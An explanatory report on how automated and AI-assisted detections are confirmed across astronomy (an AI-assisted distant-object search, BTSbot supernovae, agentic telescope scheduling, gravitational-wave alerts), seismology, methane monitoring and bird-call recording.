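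ATLAS, a survey for asteroids that might hit the Earth, has a person review detections before they reach the centre. Its software joins points that move across four images, taken in quick succession, into a short path. On 1 July 2025 the reviewer, Larry Denneau, submitted a path that he recalls in *Interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS wasn't supposed to be there* as looking like an ordinary near-Earth object. Within a day other telescopes had made hundreds of observations, and the fitted orbits showed that the object, now called 3I/ATLAS, had come from outside the Solar System.

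Denneau had to judge only whether the points were real. He says ATLAS aims to be more than 99 percent reliable at this, because other astronomers will spend telescope time on whatever it submits. The strict rules delayed the comet's discovery by about a week, because the software needed four clean detections and stars in the Milky Way kept covering the comet.

### The object found with Claude

Software engineers Joshua Wolk and Luke Farritor and AI researcher Will DePue had Claude write code to look for slow-moving objects in images that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile took in April and May 2025, during its test phase. Wolk published his account, *Claude and I Found a Dwarf Planet Candidate* (2026), on 11 November. *Scientific American* followed on 29 November with an article by Tom Metcalfe, according to the Albanian report *Astronomë amatorë gjejnë me ndihmën e inteligjencës artificiale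 një kandidat*. The news site Infobae summarises that article.

For a week the team could not find the object in any older survey, which Wolk calls "very suspicious". Then Fable 5.2, a Claude model released during the work, found a bug in the code that calculated orbits. After fixing it, the team compared 49.5 billion possible orbits with archival images and got one match. That match led to 13 images from six years between 2013 and 2019, taken with the Dark Energy Camera in Chile and the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope. Wolk reports that one orbit fits every position, including those from 2025, to within 0.08 arcseconds.

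The object's orbit takes it from 32 to 79 au from the Sun, and it is now near the far end. Readers can check the published period using these distances. The orbit's average radius is (32 + 79)/2 = 55.5 au, and Kepler's third law gives a period of 55.5^1.5, or about 413 years, close to the 410 that Wolk reports. The figures are consistent, but an orbit fitted to unrelated points would pass the same test.

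The risk of a chance match among 49.5 billion attempts depends on how close a point had to be to the predicted position to count. Suppose the archival images contain one unexplained point per 100 square arcseconds. A circle 1 arcsecond in radius then has about a 3 percent chance of containing one. If the orbits were independent and each had to match on six nights, about 50 of the 49.5 billion would match by chance. With a radius of 0.08 arcseconds, the expected number of chance matches would be far below one billionth.

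Neither calculation describes the real search exactly. Many of the 49.5 billion orbits must predict nearly the same positions, which reduces the number of chance matches. The 0.08 arcseconds comes from the final fit, after the software had adjusted the orbit to the points it had found. Wolk doesn't say how close a point had to be to count as a match during the search. He also doesn't give the number of nights, or say how many images should have shown the object but didn't. Images from the same night add little, because an object this distant moves less than 2 arcseconds an hour.

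Even so, the match is hard to explain as luck, because thirteen images supply 26 coordinates and an orbit has only six numbers to adjust. The team could measure the remaining risk of a chance match by giving the archival points the wrong dates and rerunning the search, similar to LIGO's use of time shifts.

The team had reason to suspect a bug in its code because the search had failed, but a bug that produced a false match might have gone unnoticed. Infobae reports that the amateurs had earlier used AI to plot 400 known objects beyond Neptune. The team could test the corrected code on those objects by giving it two months of positions for each and checking whether it finds the right object in older images.

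Mario Jurić, a University of Washington astronomer who leads Rubin's Solar System team, did the main outside check. He inspected the images, ran the group's data through the observatory's verification systems and concluded that the object is probably real. Wolk also thanks two other astronomers at the university for further analysis but does not describe what they did. Half a dozen amateurs with AI-assisted finds had contacted Jurić in a single week.

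### How the evidence for 2026 ED138 compares

Holman found 2026 ED138 on 13 October by running Rubin data through the program he and Napier had written. He told reporters that he immediately checked whether he or the code had made a mistake. Jurić then found 20 more detections in Rubin's catalogue, for a total of 30 on 20 nights. These 20 tested the original link because they had not been used to make it. The Asteroid Institute's precovery service found the object in Dark Energy Camera images going back to 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *Scientists Find Possible Sixth Dwarf Planet Beyond Pluto*.

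LSST:UK's *First dwarf planet candidate discovered by Rubin* (2026) reports that the MPC announced the observations. Reports published by 1 December gave no designation for the other object. On that date, 凤凰网's *在太阳系隐藏了12年！三名业余研究者借助AI找到神秘天体* (2026) reported only that the team had submitted its data. The two cannot be the same object because one is about 79 au from the Sun and the other about 46 au.

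| Evidence | Object found with Claude | 2026 ED138 |
|---|---|---|
| Search software | Code written by Claude; method not described in detail | Program by Holman and Napier |
| Rubin detections | April and May 2025; number not given | 30 on 20 nights, 4 March to 11 July 2026 |
| Archival images | 13, from two telescopes, 2013 to 2019 | Dark Energy Camera images back to 2016 |
| Who found the archival images | The discoverers, with their own code | A separate precovery service |
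| Time covered | 12 years | 10 years |
| Outside check | Jurić judged it probably real | The MPC gave it a designation |
| Public record | Wolk's account, without linked code or a list of positions | Observations and orbit from the MPC |

The archival evidence for Wolk's object covers more years, but outsiders can check the evidence for ED138 more easily. Holman welcomed the amateurs' approach but told *Scientific American* that it was unclear how the AI-assisted search had worked. He thought Claude had probably used open-source tools that Holman had developed. If so, the two searches may share software and its errors. Checking the agent's log could settle this quickly, because it should list the packages that the code imported.

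Other astronomers can check whether the object exists without the log. They could use a one-page list of the 13 archival images, with the time and measured position in each, to look at the same places in the public files. The log and code matter more for judging the search itself. Wolk told *Scientific American* that he was trying to recover several other objects, so the team had pursued more than one lead, and the log should show how many failed.

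New images would also help. Rubin photographed ED138 repeatedly in 2026, and Infobae places both objects in the same region of the sky, so Rubin may well have photographed Wolk's object too. Astronomers can use the published orbit of Wolk's object to work out where to look. Amateurs with good equipment can see ED138, according to Holman, but Wolk's object is harder to see. Sunlight weakens on its way to a distant object and again on its way back, so the object's brightness falls roughly as the fourth power of its distance. The same body would look about nine times fainter at 79 au than at 46 au.

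### An orbit is not a size

The positions can establish that an object exists and which way it is moving. They cover only about 3 percent of each object's orbit, but that is enough to find both objects again for years to come. None of the images show either object's shape, so calling either one a dwarf planet requires other evidence. Under the IAU's definition, a dwarf planet orbits the Sun, is not a moon, has not cleared its neighbourhood of other bodies, and is nearly round because of its own gravity.

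The sizes are also uncertain, because they are estimated from brightness, and a small, reflective object can look as bright as a large, dark one. For a given brightness and distance, the diameter is proportional to 1/√p, where p is the albedo, the share of sunlight the surface reflects. Wolk's figure of 590 km assumes an albedo of 0.12. His likely range of 462 to 707 km corresponds to albedos from about 0.20 down to 0.08, and he says the object may be more than 1,000 km wide, which would require an albedo of about 0.04. The estimate for ED138 is even less certain, at 600 to 1,500 km.

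Wolk calls his object a borderline candidate. Infobae writes that it could be large enough for gravity to have made it round, but the Albanian report, which draws on the same article, states this as fact.

Infrared observations would narrow the range of possible sizes, because a dark surface absorbs more sunlight than a reflective one and gives off more heat. Holman expects that determining ED138's size will take a few months. Astronomers could also wait for an object to pass in front of a star and time, at several sites, how long the star disappears. Each duration gives the length of a different line across the object. Together the lines trace its outline, which tests its size and roundness without assuming an albedo. Observers need a very accurate orbit to predict where on Earth to set up their telescopes, so the old archival positions would help with this measurement too.

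## Confirming supernovae and other short-lived events

A supernova, the explosion of a star, brightens over days or weeks and fades over months, and some of the evidence disappears much sooner. Astronomers therefore have less time to check supernovae and other short-lived sources, called transients, than to check a dwarf planet candidate, which they can look for again the next year.

Rehemtulla, Jacobson-Galán and colleagues (2025), in *The BTSbot-nearby discovery of SN 2024jlf*, describe a supernova whose early spectrum contained narrow lines from gas the star had shed in its last year. The team took the first spectrum 0.7 days after first light, and the lines vanished between 1.3 and 1.8 days. If the team had taken it a day later, they might have missed the lines, and no later observation could have recovered them.

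Gaps in a survey have the same effect. According to Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026), the telescope made no observations on eleven nights in November while engineers repaired its camera's cooling system. Rubin has no images of anything that flared and faded during those nights.

### From an alert to a public classification

The Rubin Observatory photographs a new patch of sky about every 40 seconds. Software subtracts an older image of the same patch and issues a public alert for each change within two minutes, according to La Tercera's *Observatorio Vera C. Rubin marca un hito al liberar millones de datos*. The observatory sent 800,000 alerts on 24 February 2026, its first night of public alerts, and expects up to seven million a night. In MeteoWeb's *Rubin accende il cielo in tempo reale* (2026), Eric Bellm, who leads the alert production group, says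 the system should give anyone enough notice to arrange urgent follow-up.

An alert means only that two images differ. *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) explains that surveys usually set the threshold at five standard deviations above the noise, and that faulty subtractions also trigger alerts. Classifiers separate these "bogus" alerts from real ones with more than 99 percent accuracy. Even so, a 1 percent error rate on seven million alerts a night would mean 70,000 mistakes.

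The alerts go to services called brokers, which pass them on to astronomers. Brokers also add information to the alerts, such as classifier scores and matches with known stars. Each research team then applies its own filter. A supernova team, for example, might discard any alert at the position of a catalogued star.

Universe Today's *Rubin Alert Leads to First Follow-Up Observations and Detection of Four Supernovae* describes the first run of the whole process with real Rubin alerts. The ANTARES broker flagged likely supernovae, and a second program, GOATS, selected targets and submitted observing requests to a network of telescopes. The team responded to 18 alerts and classified four supernovae.

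The spectrum adds new evidence because it spreads the light by wavelength, which lets astronomers identify the elements in the explosion. Strong hydrogen lines indicate a Type II supernova, which comes from a massive star that kept its outer layers. A Type Ia supernova, which comes from an exploding white dwarf, lacks hydrogen lines and usually has a strong silicon line. Discovery images don't show these lines, so the two Type Ia supernovae in the NOIRLab run could have looked much like the Type II in those images.

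The last step is a report to the Transient Name Server, the International Astronomical Union's official channel. A discovery report gives the position, the time and brightness of the detection, the time of the last observation that showed nothing there, and the group and survey responsible. The server assigns a name that begins with AT, for astronomical transient. A later classification report adds the type, usually with the spectrum and a redshift, and a confirmed supernova's prefix changes to SN. Anyone can then re-examine the spectrum. But the server lists only what people or programs report, so it cannot show how many candidates a classifier rejected.

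### BTSbot and SN 2023tyk

In October 2023, software completed all these steps for a supernova without human help for the first time. The data came from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey camera at Palomar Observatory in California. Its Bright Transient Survey tries to obtain a spectrum of every transient outside our galaxy that reaches a set brightness. A fixed filter reduced more than 100,000 alerts a night to about 50 new candidates, of which about seven were bright transients. For five years, people had picked out the bright transients by eye.

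Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. III. BTSbot*, trained a classifier to do it instead. BTSbot reads three small images (the new one, the reference and their difference) along with 25 numbers, such as the source's age and the distance to the nearest catalogued object. It returns a score between 0 and 1. The training set held 608,943 alerts from 19,558 sources:

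- 5,206 were bright transients that the survey had confirmed with spectra.
- 8,824 were mostly supernovae too faint for the survey.
- 1,126 were variable sources, such as active galaxies.
- 4,402 were candidates that people had looked at and not saved.

The team had no spectra to check that last group and assumed that the people had been right. If people tended to miss one kind of supernova, BTSbot may have learned to miss it too. The tests would not reveal this, because their correct answers came from the same catalogues. On sources kept out of training, BTSbot found every bright transient. In a later sample it found 98.7 percent and missed two, one close to the centre of a very bright galaxy and one beside two bright stars.

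BTSbot only scores alerts, and fixed rules determine what happens next. If a source had at least two alerts that scored 0.5 or more while it was bright enough, the software saved it and requested an observation from the SED Machine, a robotic spectrograph. For SN 2023tyk, another program turned the spectrograph's data into a spectrum, a separate classifier called SNIascore identified it as a Type Ia supernova, and the software sent the result to the Transient Name Server. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the explosion occurred on 3 October, BTSbot detected it on 5 October, and the announcement came on 7 October.

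| Step | Carried out by | Independent of the discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | BTSbot and fixed rules | No, it used the discovery images |
| Spectrum | SED Machine | Largely: another telescope and another kind of measurement, but at the same observatory and at a position from the discovery images |
| Classification | SNIascore | Yes in its input, which was the spectrum, though its developers overlapped with BTSbot's |
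| Public report | Automatic submission | No, it passed on the classification |

The spectrum counts as confirmation because it could have shown that BTSbot was wrong. Follow-up confirmed 92.6 percent of the 296 sources that BTSbot saved that month as transients outside our galaxy, leaving about 22 unconfirmed. Excluding supernovae slightly too faint for the survey, most of BTSbot's false positives in tests were active galaxies and flaring white dwarfs.

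The records are good enough for an audit. The broker stores each classifier's score with its version number, and the software posts a comment on a source's page whenever it saves the source or requests an observation. The version number matters because version 1.0 selected SN 2023tyk, while most of the published test results are for version 1.0.1, which the team trained after removing some mislabelled sources. The team found that the two versions performed nearly identically.

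### Faster requests in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the automatic process was routine. BTSbot had sent more than 1,200 requests for spectra, and about 96 percent of the sources it identified in its first eight months were real transients outside our galaxy. Since SN 2023tyk, it had requested spectra of more than 200 other Type Ia supernovae, which SNIascore then classified.

A newer program, BTSbot-nearby, uses the same classifier to catch explosions in their first hours. It requested the early spectrum of SN 2024jlf, which the SED Machine began about 7 minutes after the source passed the filter. When people make the request, the delay is typically about a day, since they often look through candidates the next morning. In 2025 the Swift space telescope began observing another supernova, SN 2025qtt, 6 minutes after BTSbot-nearby found it and requested observations.

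Faster decisions are based on less evidence. Between October 2023 and April 2025, 77 sources passed the BTSbot-nearby filter, and about 90 percent were real nearby transients. Most of the others were distant supernovae that happened to line up with a nearby galaxy.

BTSbot's developers do not expect it to work consistently on another survey's images, so Rubin needs new classifiers. *Pre-training vision models for the classification of alerts from wide-field time-domain surveys* (2025) uses BTSbot's training set to test models pretrained on other astronomical images. Such pretraining could reduce the number of labelled alerts a new survey must collect before its classifier is useful.

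### How the choice of targets shapes the sample

The Rubin Observatory will find far more transients than spectrographs can observe. Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues expect the share with spectra to fall sharply, so counts of confirmed events will depend more and more on which kinds of events the selection program tends to choose.

Suppose a season's candidates include 1,000 explosions of type A and 1,000 of type B. Their types are not known in advance, but the agent prioritises bright sources in large galaxies, and type A occurs there more often. It therefore requests a spectrum for 40 percent of the type A events and 10 percent of the type B events.

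| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Real number among the candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability of follow-up | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Confirmed | 400 | 100 |
| Corrected number | 400 / 0.4 = 1,000 | 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 |
| Typical error from chance | ±39 | ±95 |

The confirmed counts make A look four times as common. Checking the confirmed events one by one would not reveal the problem, because every spectrum may be good and every classification correct.

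The correction gives each confirmed event a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability that the agent would select it. A confirmed A event then counts as 2.5 events and a confirmed B event as 10. In practice π varies between candidates, so the estimate for a type is the sum of 1/π over its confirmed events, which is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The estimate for B is less certain because each confirmed event represents more unseen ones.

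The correction requires the probability, at the time of the decision, that each candidate would be selected, and many systems never have one to record. An agent that always takes the ten highest-ranked candidates selects each with a probability of 1 or 0. Confidence scores like those in the Ganyu solar telescope's log can't replace selection probabilities, because they describe how sure an agent is rather than how often it would make the same choice. The cleanest solution is to have a fixed program draw targets at random, with odds based on the agent's ranking. If the model is still available, an auditor could also rerun the agent many times on the same night's list and count how often it picks each candidate.

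The team also has to correct for failed observations. Suppose the agent selects 400 of 1,000 A events and 100 of 1,000 fainter B events for spectra. If 90 percent of the A spectra and 50 percent of the B spectra succeed, the agent confirms 360 and 50 events. Dividing these counts by the selection probabilities alone, 0.4 and 0.1, gives 900 and 500, which are both too low. To recover 1,000 of each, the team has to divide by the selection probability multiplied by the chance of success, which is 0.36 for A and 0.05 for B.

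The method fails when the selection probability is zero. If the agent never follows up type C, the sample contains no C events to weight, however many occurred. BTSbot-nearby, for example, considers only transients close to a galaxy that a particular catalogue lists at a distance under 60 megaparsecs (about 200 million light-years). Most of the nearby transients it missed were in galaxies absent from the catalogue. A few were far outside their galaxies, a group that Rehemtulla and colleagues call small but astrophysically important. The team knew about these misses because other surveys with different rules had found them.

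A small random sample gives every candidate some chance of being selected. If that chance were at least 1 percent, the agent would confirm about ten of 1,000 C events, and the corrected count would be 1,000, give or take about 315. This is imprecise but enough to show that C is common. Random selection also improves later classifiers. All of BTSbot's positive examples had spectra, so an event that nobody selects for a spectrum cannot become a positive example.

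### A proposal to weigh what waiting would cost

*Toward decision-aware AI for LSST-scale time-domain astronomy* (Bom, Mahabal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system for Rubin alerts should choose actions as well as label objects. When a source has a 60 percent probability of being a Type Ia supernova, the decision whether to take a spectrum tonight also depends on what astronomers would lose by waiting.

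Suppose, as an invented example, that a spectrum of an ordinary Type Ia supernova is worth 1 point tonight or tomorrow, while a spectrum of a rare explosion is worth 10 points tonight but only 2 tomorrow, after its early lines have gone. Candidate X has a 60 percent chance of being a Type Ia and a 40 percent chance of being the rare kind. Its spectrum is worth 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 points tonight and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 tomorrow, so waiting loses 3.2 points. For candidate Y, which has a 95 percent chance of being a Type Ia and a 5 percent chance of being the rare kind, waiting loses only 0.4. X should go first, although its classification is much less certain.

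In the proposed system, a large model trained on many kinds of astronomical data would estimate what a source might be and how it might change. An AI agent would compare options, such as taking a spectrum, taking an image in blue light or waiting, then recommend one and explain why. People would set the goals and limits and be able to overrule the agent. Bom and colleagues want anomalies and physically ambiguous events to remain under human direction.

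The proposal has no track record of real decisions, and the agent's choices would depend heavily on the points assigned to each event. Somebody gave the rare explosion in the example 10 points, but if they had given it 2, little would have been lost by waiting. Bom and colleagues recognise this and warn that software built for supernova cosmology will favour the supernovae cosmologists want. They call for value functions that outsiders can inspect, and for logs of each action and its objective. Outsiders could use those logs to see why the agent chose a given action, but to correct the counts afterwards they would also need the probability that the agent would choose it.

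### The Agentic Observer Hackathon

In October 2026, 102 teams entered systems in a competition that tested decisions of this kind in simulation. *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's simulated survey of stars, galaxies and quasars (galaxies with very bright, feeding black holes). None of the targets faded, but some observing requests had deadlines. At each step, a system could choose where to point, which targets to observe and for how long, or it could wait, report an instrument fault or stop. Weather, earthquakes and faults interfered with the observations, and some campaigns also lost earlier data.

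The organisers ran each system three times on each of four campaigns that the teams had not seen. Each campaign had 28,351 to 35,000 targets and 128 to 214 nights. A system earned points for observed targets, requests completed on time and correct fault reports. It lost 50 points for each missed target on a required list, up to 200 for uneven coverage of the sky, and 150 for each false fault report after the first two.

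The best system scored 33,576. The median was 27,047, slightly below the 27,101 scored by the better of the organisers' two baseline programs, and 46 teams beat both baselines. All six leading systems used human-written exposure planners, checked the language model's output in code and fell back on rules if it failed. Language models mostly helped to choose strategies, plan ahead and extract facts from the observatory's written log.

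Reading that log helped in some cases but not in others. In an extra test, a noisy log in several languages announced faults in the guide camera. Three systems correctly reported 69 to 86 faults with a language model and at most 4 without one, a difference worth roughly 64,000 to 72,000 points per system. The six leading systems did well even without a model, because the loss of light was large enough to notice in the exposures. In two tests with subtler faults or revised notices, a model made little difference to the median score, and most systems reported few of the announced problems.

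The systems also handled new priorities poorly. When the organisers changed the climate or the scale of the survey, the ranking of 27 leading systems stayed close to the original, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.87. When they changed the scientific priorities and scoring rules, the correlation fell to 0.38. An observatory therefore cannot assume that the best agent for one survey will suit another.

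The ranking needs some caution because the typical gap between neighbouring teams was 92 points, less than the typical uncertainty of 149 points in a team's score. Also, the teams in second and 73rd place were scored on their best three runs per campaign, out of at least 15, while the other teams couldn't choose their best runs. Wang and colleagues disclose this, but picking the best of many runs favours lucky runs.

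The simulation's organisers chose the required targets at random, regardless of type or brightness. In a practice campaign, a baseline program completed 434 of 435 required targets but only about 73 percent of the rest, and it completed fewer of the targets that needed long exposures. The completed required targets were therefore an almost unbiased sample within a larger, biased one. A real survey could usefully do the same by requiring observations of a randomly chosen set of targets.

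### Gravitational-wave alerts and their retractions

Gravitational-wave astronomers face an even shorter deadline. The visible glow from a merger of two neutron stars can fade within days, so astronomers have to start looking for it before anyone is certain that the signal is real. In 2010, when the blind injection appeared, LIGO and Virgo alerted only partner observatories. They and the Japanese detector KAGRA now publish alerts that anyone can use.

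The first notice is automatic and can arrive within a minute of the signal. It includes the candidate's false-alarm rate. In the observing run that ended in November 2025, the collaborations called a merger candidate significant if that rate was below one a month. They also sent out notices for weaker candidates, with a warning label.

The probability that a candidate is false differs from this rate because it also depends on how often the detectors record real mergers. If noise passes the threshold once a month and the detectors also record eight real mergers a month, about one significant alert in nine is false. If real mergers were ten times rarer, more than half of these alerts would be false. The alerts therefore also give an estimated probability that the source is terrestrial, meaning noise.

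Scientists on call then review each significant candidate. They check the state of the detectors, look for disturbances near the time of the signal, and confirm the alert or publish a retraction. The review catches errors that the statistics miss. In August 2019 the collaborations retracted a candidate called S190822c, which had a stated false-alarm rate of less than one in a billion years, because it came from noise in the detector. A calculated rate is reliable only if the noise resembles the noise already measured, and a new kind of disturbance may not.

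Months later, the collaborations search all the data again with better calibration and a fuller measurement of the noise. Their catalogue for April to September 2019 contains 39 candidates. They had announced 26 of these at the time and found the other 13 only in the later analysis. The catalogue also leaves out some alerts that nobody had retracted, so a candidate that passes the rapid review can still be dropped later.

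Teams that use agents to find supernovae could work the same way. An agent's first report would state the version of the search and a false-alarm rate measured on scrambled or artificial data. A named person would review the strongest candidates within hours, and a fixed program would search the complete data at the end of the season. An agent that points telescopes in response to other people's alerts also has to act on retractions, or it will keep observing a source that does not exist. The retracted alert and the observations it prompted should stay in the log, because those observations used telescope time that other candidates could have had.

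## Confirming detections in seismology, satellite monitoring and wildlife recording

On Earth, people can sometimes check a signal by visiting its source. An engineer can inspect a leaking valve, and an ecologist can look for a bird. But an earthquake, like a supernova, happens only once. In the cases below, classifiers and fixed programs made the detections and people checked them, with no AI agent involved. An agent doing the same work would face the same errors.

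### How false earthquakes enter a catalogue

An earthquake sends out P waves, which compress the ground, and slower S waves, which shake it from side to side. A classifier called a picker marks when each wave reaches a station. Another program, the associator, groups these "picks" by earthquake and estimates where and when each earthquake began. A third program refines the location. Because the associator has only four values to estimate for each earthquake (latitude, longitude, depth and time), it can often find an earthquake that fits four unrelated picks.

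*QuakeConsensus* (Liao and Lee, 2026) lists the ways an associator can go wrong. It can split one earthquake into several, merge two into one, build an event from picks that belong to no earthquake, or put a real earthquake in the wrong place. These errors are difficult to count because an event missing from the official catalogue may be false or a small earthquake that analysts never located.

Liao and Lee therefore used real picks from Taiwan to build two tests in which they had matched picks to known earthquakes. The regional test has 28,129 earthquakes. Each is the only earthquake in a 20-minute window, which also contains a median of 178 unrelated picks that the team had shifted by random times. The other test has 11,917 earthquakes from 3 to 8 April 2024, after a magnitude 7.4 earthquake near Hualien. In this test, the team shifted the P and S picks of each unrelated detection together,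 so each pair still looked like an earthquake recorded at one station.

| Program | Regional: false events | Regional: missed earthquakes | Hualien: false events | Hualien: missed earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyOcto | 6.7% | 8.9% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| REAL | 10.2% | 15.9% | 38.0% | 31.2% |
| Backproj3D | 9.5% | 18.1% | 46.8% | 11.1% |
| GENIE | 5.3% | 13.6% | 11.8% | 35.7% |
| GaMMA | 9.3% | 25.2% | 44.3% | 60.7% |
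| Events found by at least two programs | 4.2% | 7.3% | 11.5% | 15.9% |

The false share is a percentage of reported events, and the missed share is a percentage of real earthquakes (100 percent minus completeness). An earthquake placed more than 20 kilometres from its true location or 2 seconds from its true time counts as both false and missed.

The five programs produced between 8,412 and 19,910 events from the same Hualien picks. If an agent built the catalogue, its choice of program could more than double the apparent number of aftershocks.

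Keeping only events that at least two programs placed within 4 seconds and 15 kilometres of each other removed many false ones. In the regional test, 27 percent of the events found by exactly two programs were false, compared with 1 percent of those found by all five. But requiring all five to agree would have discarded so many real earthquakes that the F1 score, which accounts for both false and missed events, would have fallen from 0.942 to 0.802.

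These votes are not fully independent, because all five programs received the same picks from one picker. Voting does not remove errors that several programs share, such as merging the same two aftershocks. Liao and Lee developed both the voting method and Backproj3D, and they ran the programs with routine or default settings instead of tuning them for the tests, so another team might get a different ranking.

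### Checking an earthquake with people and other stations

Analysts can check the recordings behind a new event to judge whether the picks mark real waves. *Evaluating Multi-station Phase Picking Algorithm Phase Neural Operator (PhaseNO) on Local Seismic Networks* (2025) describes a review in which the researchers inspect 100 randomly chosen new events from each region. If 90 of the 100 were real, the true share among all new events in that region would probably lie between 82 and 95 percent. Mixing in known earthquakes and stretches of noise, as in a blind test, would strengthen the review.

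Another station network can provide a more independent check, because the times when an earthquake's waves should reach other stations can be calculated from its location and time. If P waves travel at 6 kilometres per second and S waves at 3.5, a station 42 kilometres from the source should record them 7 and 12 seconds after the earthquake begins. If several stations that the associator never used show both waves at the predicted times, the event is almost certainly real. If they show nothing, that is evidence against the event only if the stations are close and quiet enough to detect an earthquake of that size.

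Agents in seismology have mostly been used for tasks other than detection. *TREMORS* (2026) fetches recordings and station details from several data centres, and *Seismology modeling agent* (2025) connects a language model to software that simulates seismic waves. *FA-Agent* (2026) comes closer to detection because it marks when the first waves arrive in surveys of underground rock. Its developers tested it on partly artificial recordings with known arrival times before applying it to field data. They also cite an agent by Liu and colleagues that carries out seismological analyses in several steps and keeps a chain of evidence for auditors. There appears to be no published case of an agent reporting a new earthquake that seismologists outside its team then confirmed.

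### How analysts review a methane plume

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which finds large methane leaks in satellite images and notifies governments and companies. Methane absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths. A fixed program compares the light in each pixel with methane's absorption pattern and produces a map of excess methane. Roads, solar panels and desert dunes can have a similar pattern, so the map also shows methane where there is none.

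A classifier then looks for plumes in the map. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this step on 200 full images from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. A simple rule that marked high methane values found 225 of 311 known plumes but raised 79,273 false alarms. The system that MARS adopted, which averages the output of five separately trained classifiers, found 207 plumes and raised 1,501 false alarms.

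Giving a classifier the location of each image reduced false alarms further. The team left locations out of the working system because the classifier might learn where earlier leaks had occurred and then do poorly in new places.

Analysts compare each flagged plume with the wind, maps of pipelines and other equipment, and images of the same place from other dates. Methane plumes drift downwind and change shape, but a road looks much the same in every image. At least two analysts independently checked each plume in the team's dataset, and a third had to agree before MARS notified anyone. In its first eleven months in use, the classifier processed 25,024 images, and analysts verified 2,851 plumes and sent 834 notifications.

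UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UNEP statement from July, reports that AI had flagged 80 to 85 percent of confirmed detections before expert review. Analysts must have found the rest another way. The percentage doesn't measure how many leaks the system misses, because both the software and the analysts may have missed some.

### When another satellite sees nothing

A second satellite can photograph the same place, but the leak may have stopped by then. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large leak that EMIT recorded on 21 February 2026. The paper's software flagged it on 24 February, and a team operating another satellite, Tanager-1, arranged an observation of the site for 27 February, which showed no plume.

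An empty image from a second satellite six days later is weak evidence against the original detection of a leak. Suppose 98 of 100 leak alerts are real and half of the leaks stop within six days. Even if the second satellite detects every remaining leak, its images will be empty for 49 real leaks and 2 false alerts. An alert followed by an empty image would therefore still have about a 96 percent chance of being real.

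The NASA software has a good record with large plumes because it reports a plume only if the light closely matches methane's absorption pattern. In the first three months of 2026, it processed 7,976 images and reported 46 plumes. Analysts judged 43 of them correct and one incorrect, and could not settle the other two. Analysts needed about 26 minutes to verify and outline a plume, and about 10 minutes to reject a false one.

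The analysts' labels can also be wrong. When the NASA team ran the software on images from 2024 and 2025, it produced 646 strong detections, 247 of which were missing from the analysts' labels. Scoring the software against those labels would have counted all 247 as errors. The team then inspected them, accepting 157 as real plumes, rejecting 37 and leaving 53 undecided. The inspectors knew that the software had flagged all of them, which may have made them more likely to accept the detections.

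*Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes a similar result from another classifier, tested on 20,000 EMIT images in which NASA expected few plumes. The classifier reported 1,513 plumes, and the researchers judged 355 of them likely to be real.

### Finding the leak on the ground

An engineer who finds the broken equipment can both confirm the plume and explain it. In 2025 MARS detected methane from the Zaggut Station, part of an oil field in Libya, where wind had blown out a flare and gas was escaping unburned. The operator relit the flare on 6 June 2025, and later images were consistent with its account that the release had ended. In Oman, operators traced another set of plumes to a faulty valve and a leaking pipe, and repaired both within 48 hours of being notified.

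The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* proposes a standard procedure for such checks. The operator would look for the source and report what it found, a government official would verify the report, and UNEP could use further satellite data to check whether a repair worked. The most urgent cases should take no more than 30 days. The satellite check is useful because an operator may prefer to report that a leak was small or has already stopped.

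By November 2026, MARS had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to a UNEP statement in Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports that MARS had issued more than 5,000 alerts in 33 countries by July, but that only 13 percent received any response. Dividing the number of sources by the number of alerts doesn't give a success rate, because one source can cause many alerts. Alerts can also go unanswered whether or not the leak is real, so the known repairs are a poor basis for estimating the false alert rate.

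### From a sound or photograph to a species

Ecologists leave microphones outdoors for long periods and use classifiers to search the recordings for animal calls. The classifier gives each possible species a score between 0 and 1, and ecologists keep the detections above a threshold. *A Bird Song Detector for improving bird identification through Deep Learning* (2025) tested BirdNET, a widely used classifier, on birds in Spain's Doñana National Park, using the default threshold of 0.1 and a stricter one of 0.6.

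*Beyond Discrimination* (2026) notes that the scores from such classifiers do not match real probabilities and that ecologists often choose thresholds arbitrarily. A score of 0.6, for example, does not mean a 60 percent chance that the identification is right. The relationship between score and accuracy also changes with the habitat and the recorder, so a threshold that works in one forest may fail in another.

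*A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026), a study of sounds in an African savanna, describes a way to set better thresholds. Its software removes species that a location model rates as unlikely at the site, then discards detections that score below 0.50. It exports a random sample of the remaining clips, spread across species and scores, for experts to check. Each clip comes with a spectrogram, a picture of how the pitch changes over time.

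Once experts have labelled the clips, the software estimates the probability that a detection with score c is correct:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × ln(c / (1 − c)))))

The labelled clips determine a and b. If a is −1 and b is 1.5, a detection with a score of 0.50 has only a 27 percent chance of being correct, and the score has to reach about 0.89 for a 90 percent chance. The software calculates a separate threshold for each species with at least eight labelled clips, including both correct and incorrect ones.

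Eight clips give only a rough estimate, and a rare species may have no correct clips. In that case, the software can use only the curve for all species together, which mostly reflects common birds. A rare bird whose call resembles a common one could easily need a higher threshold.

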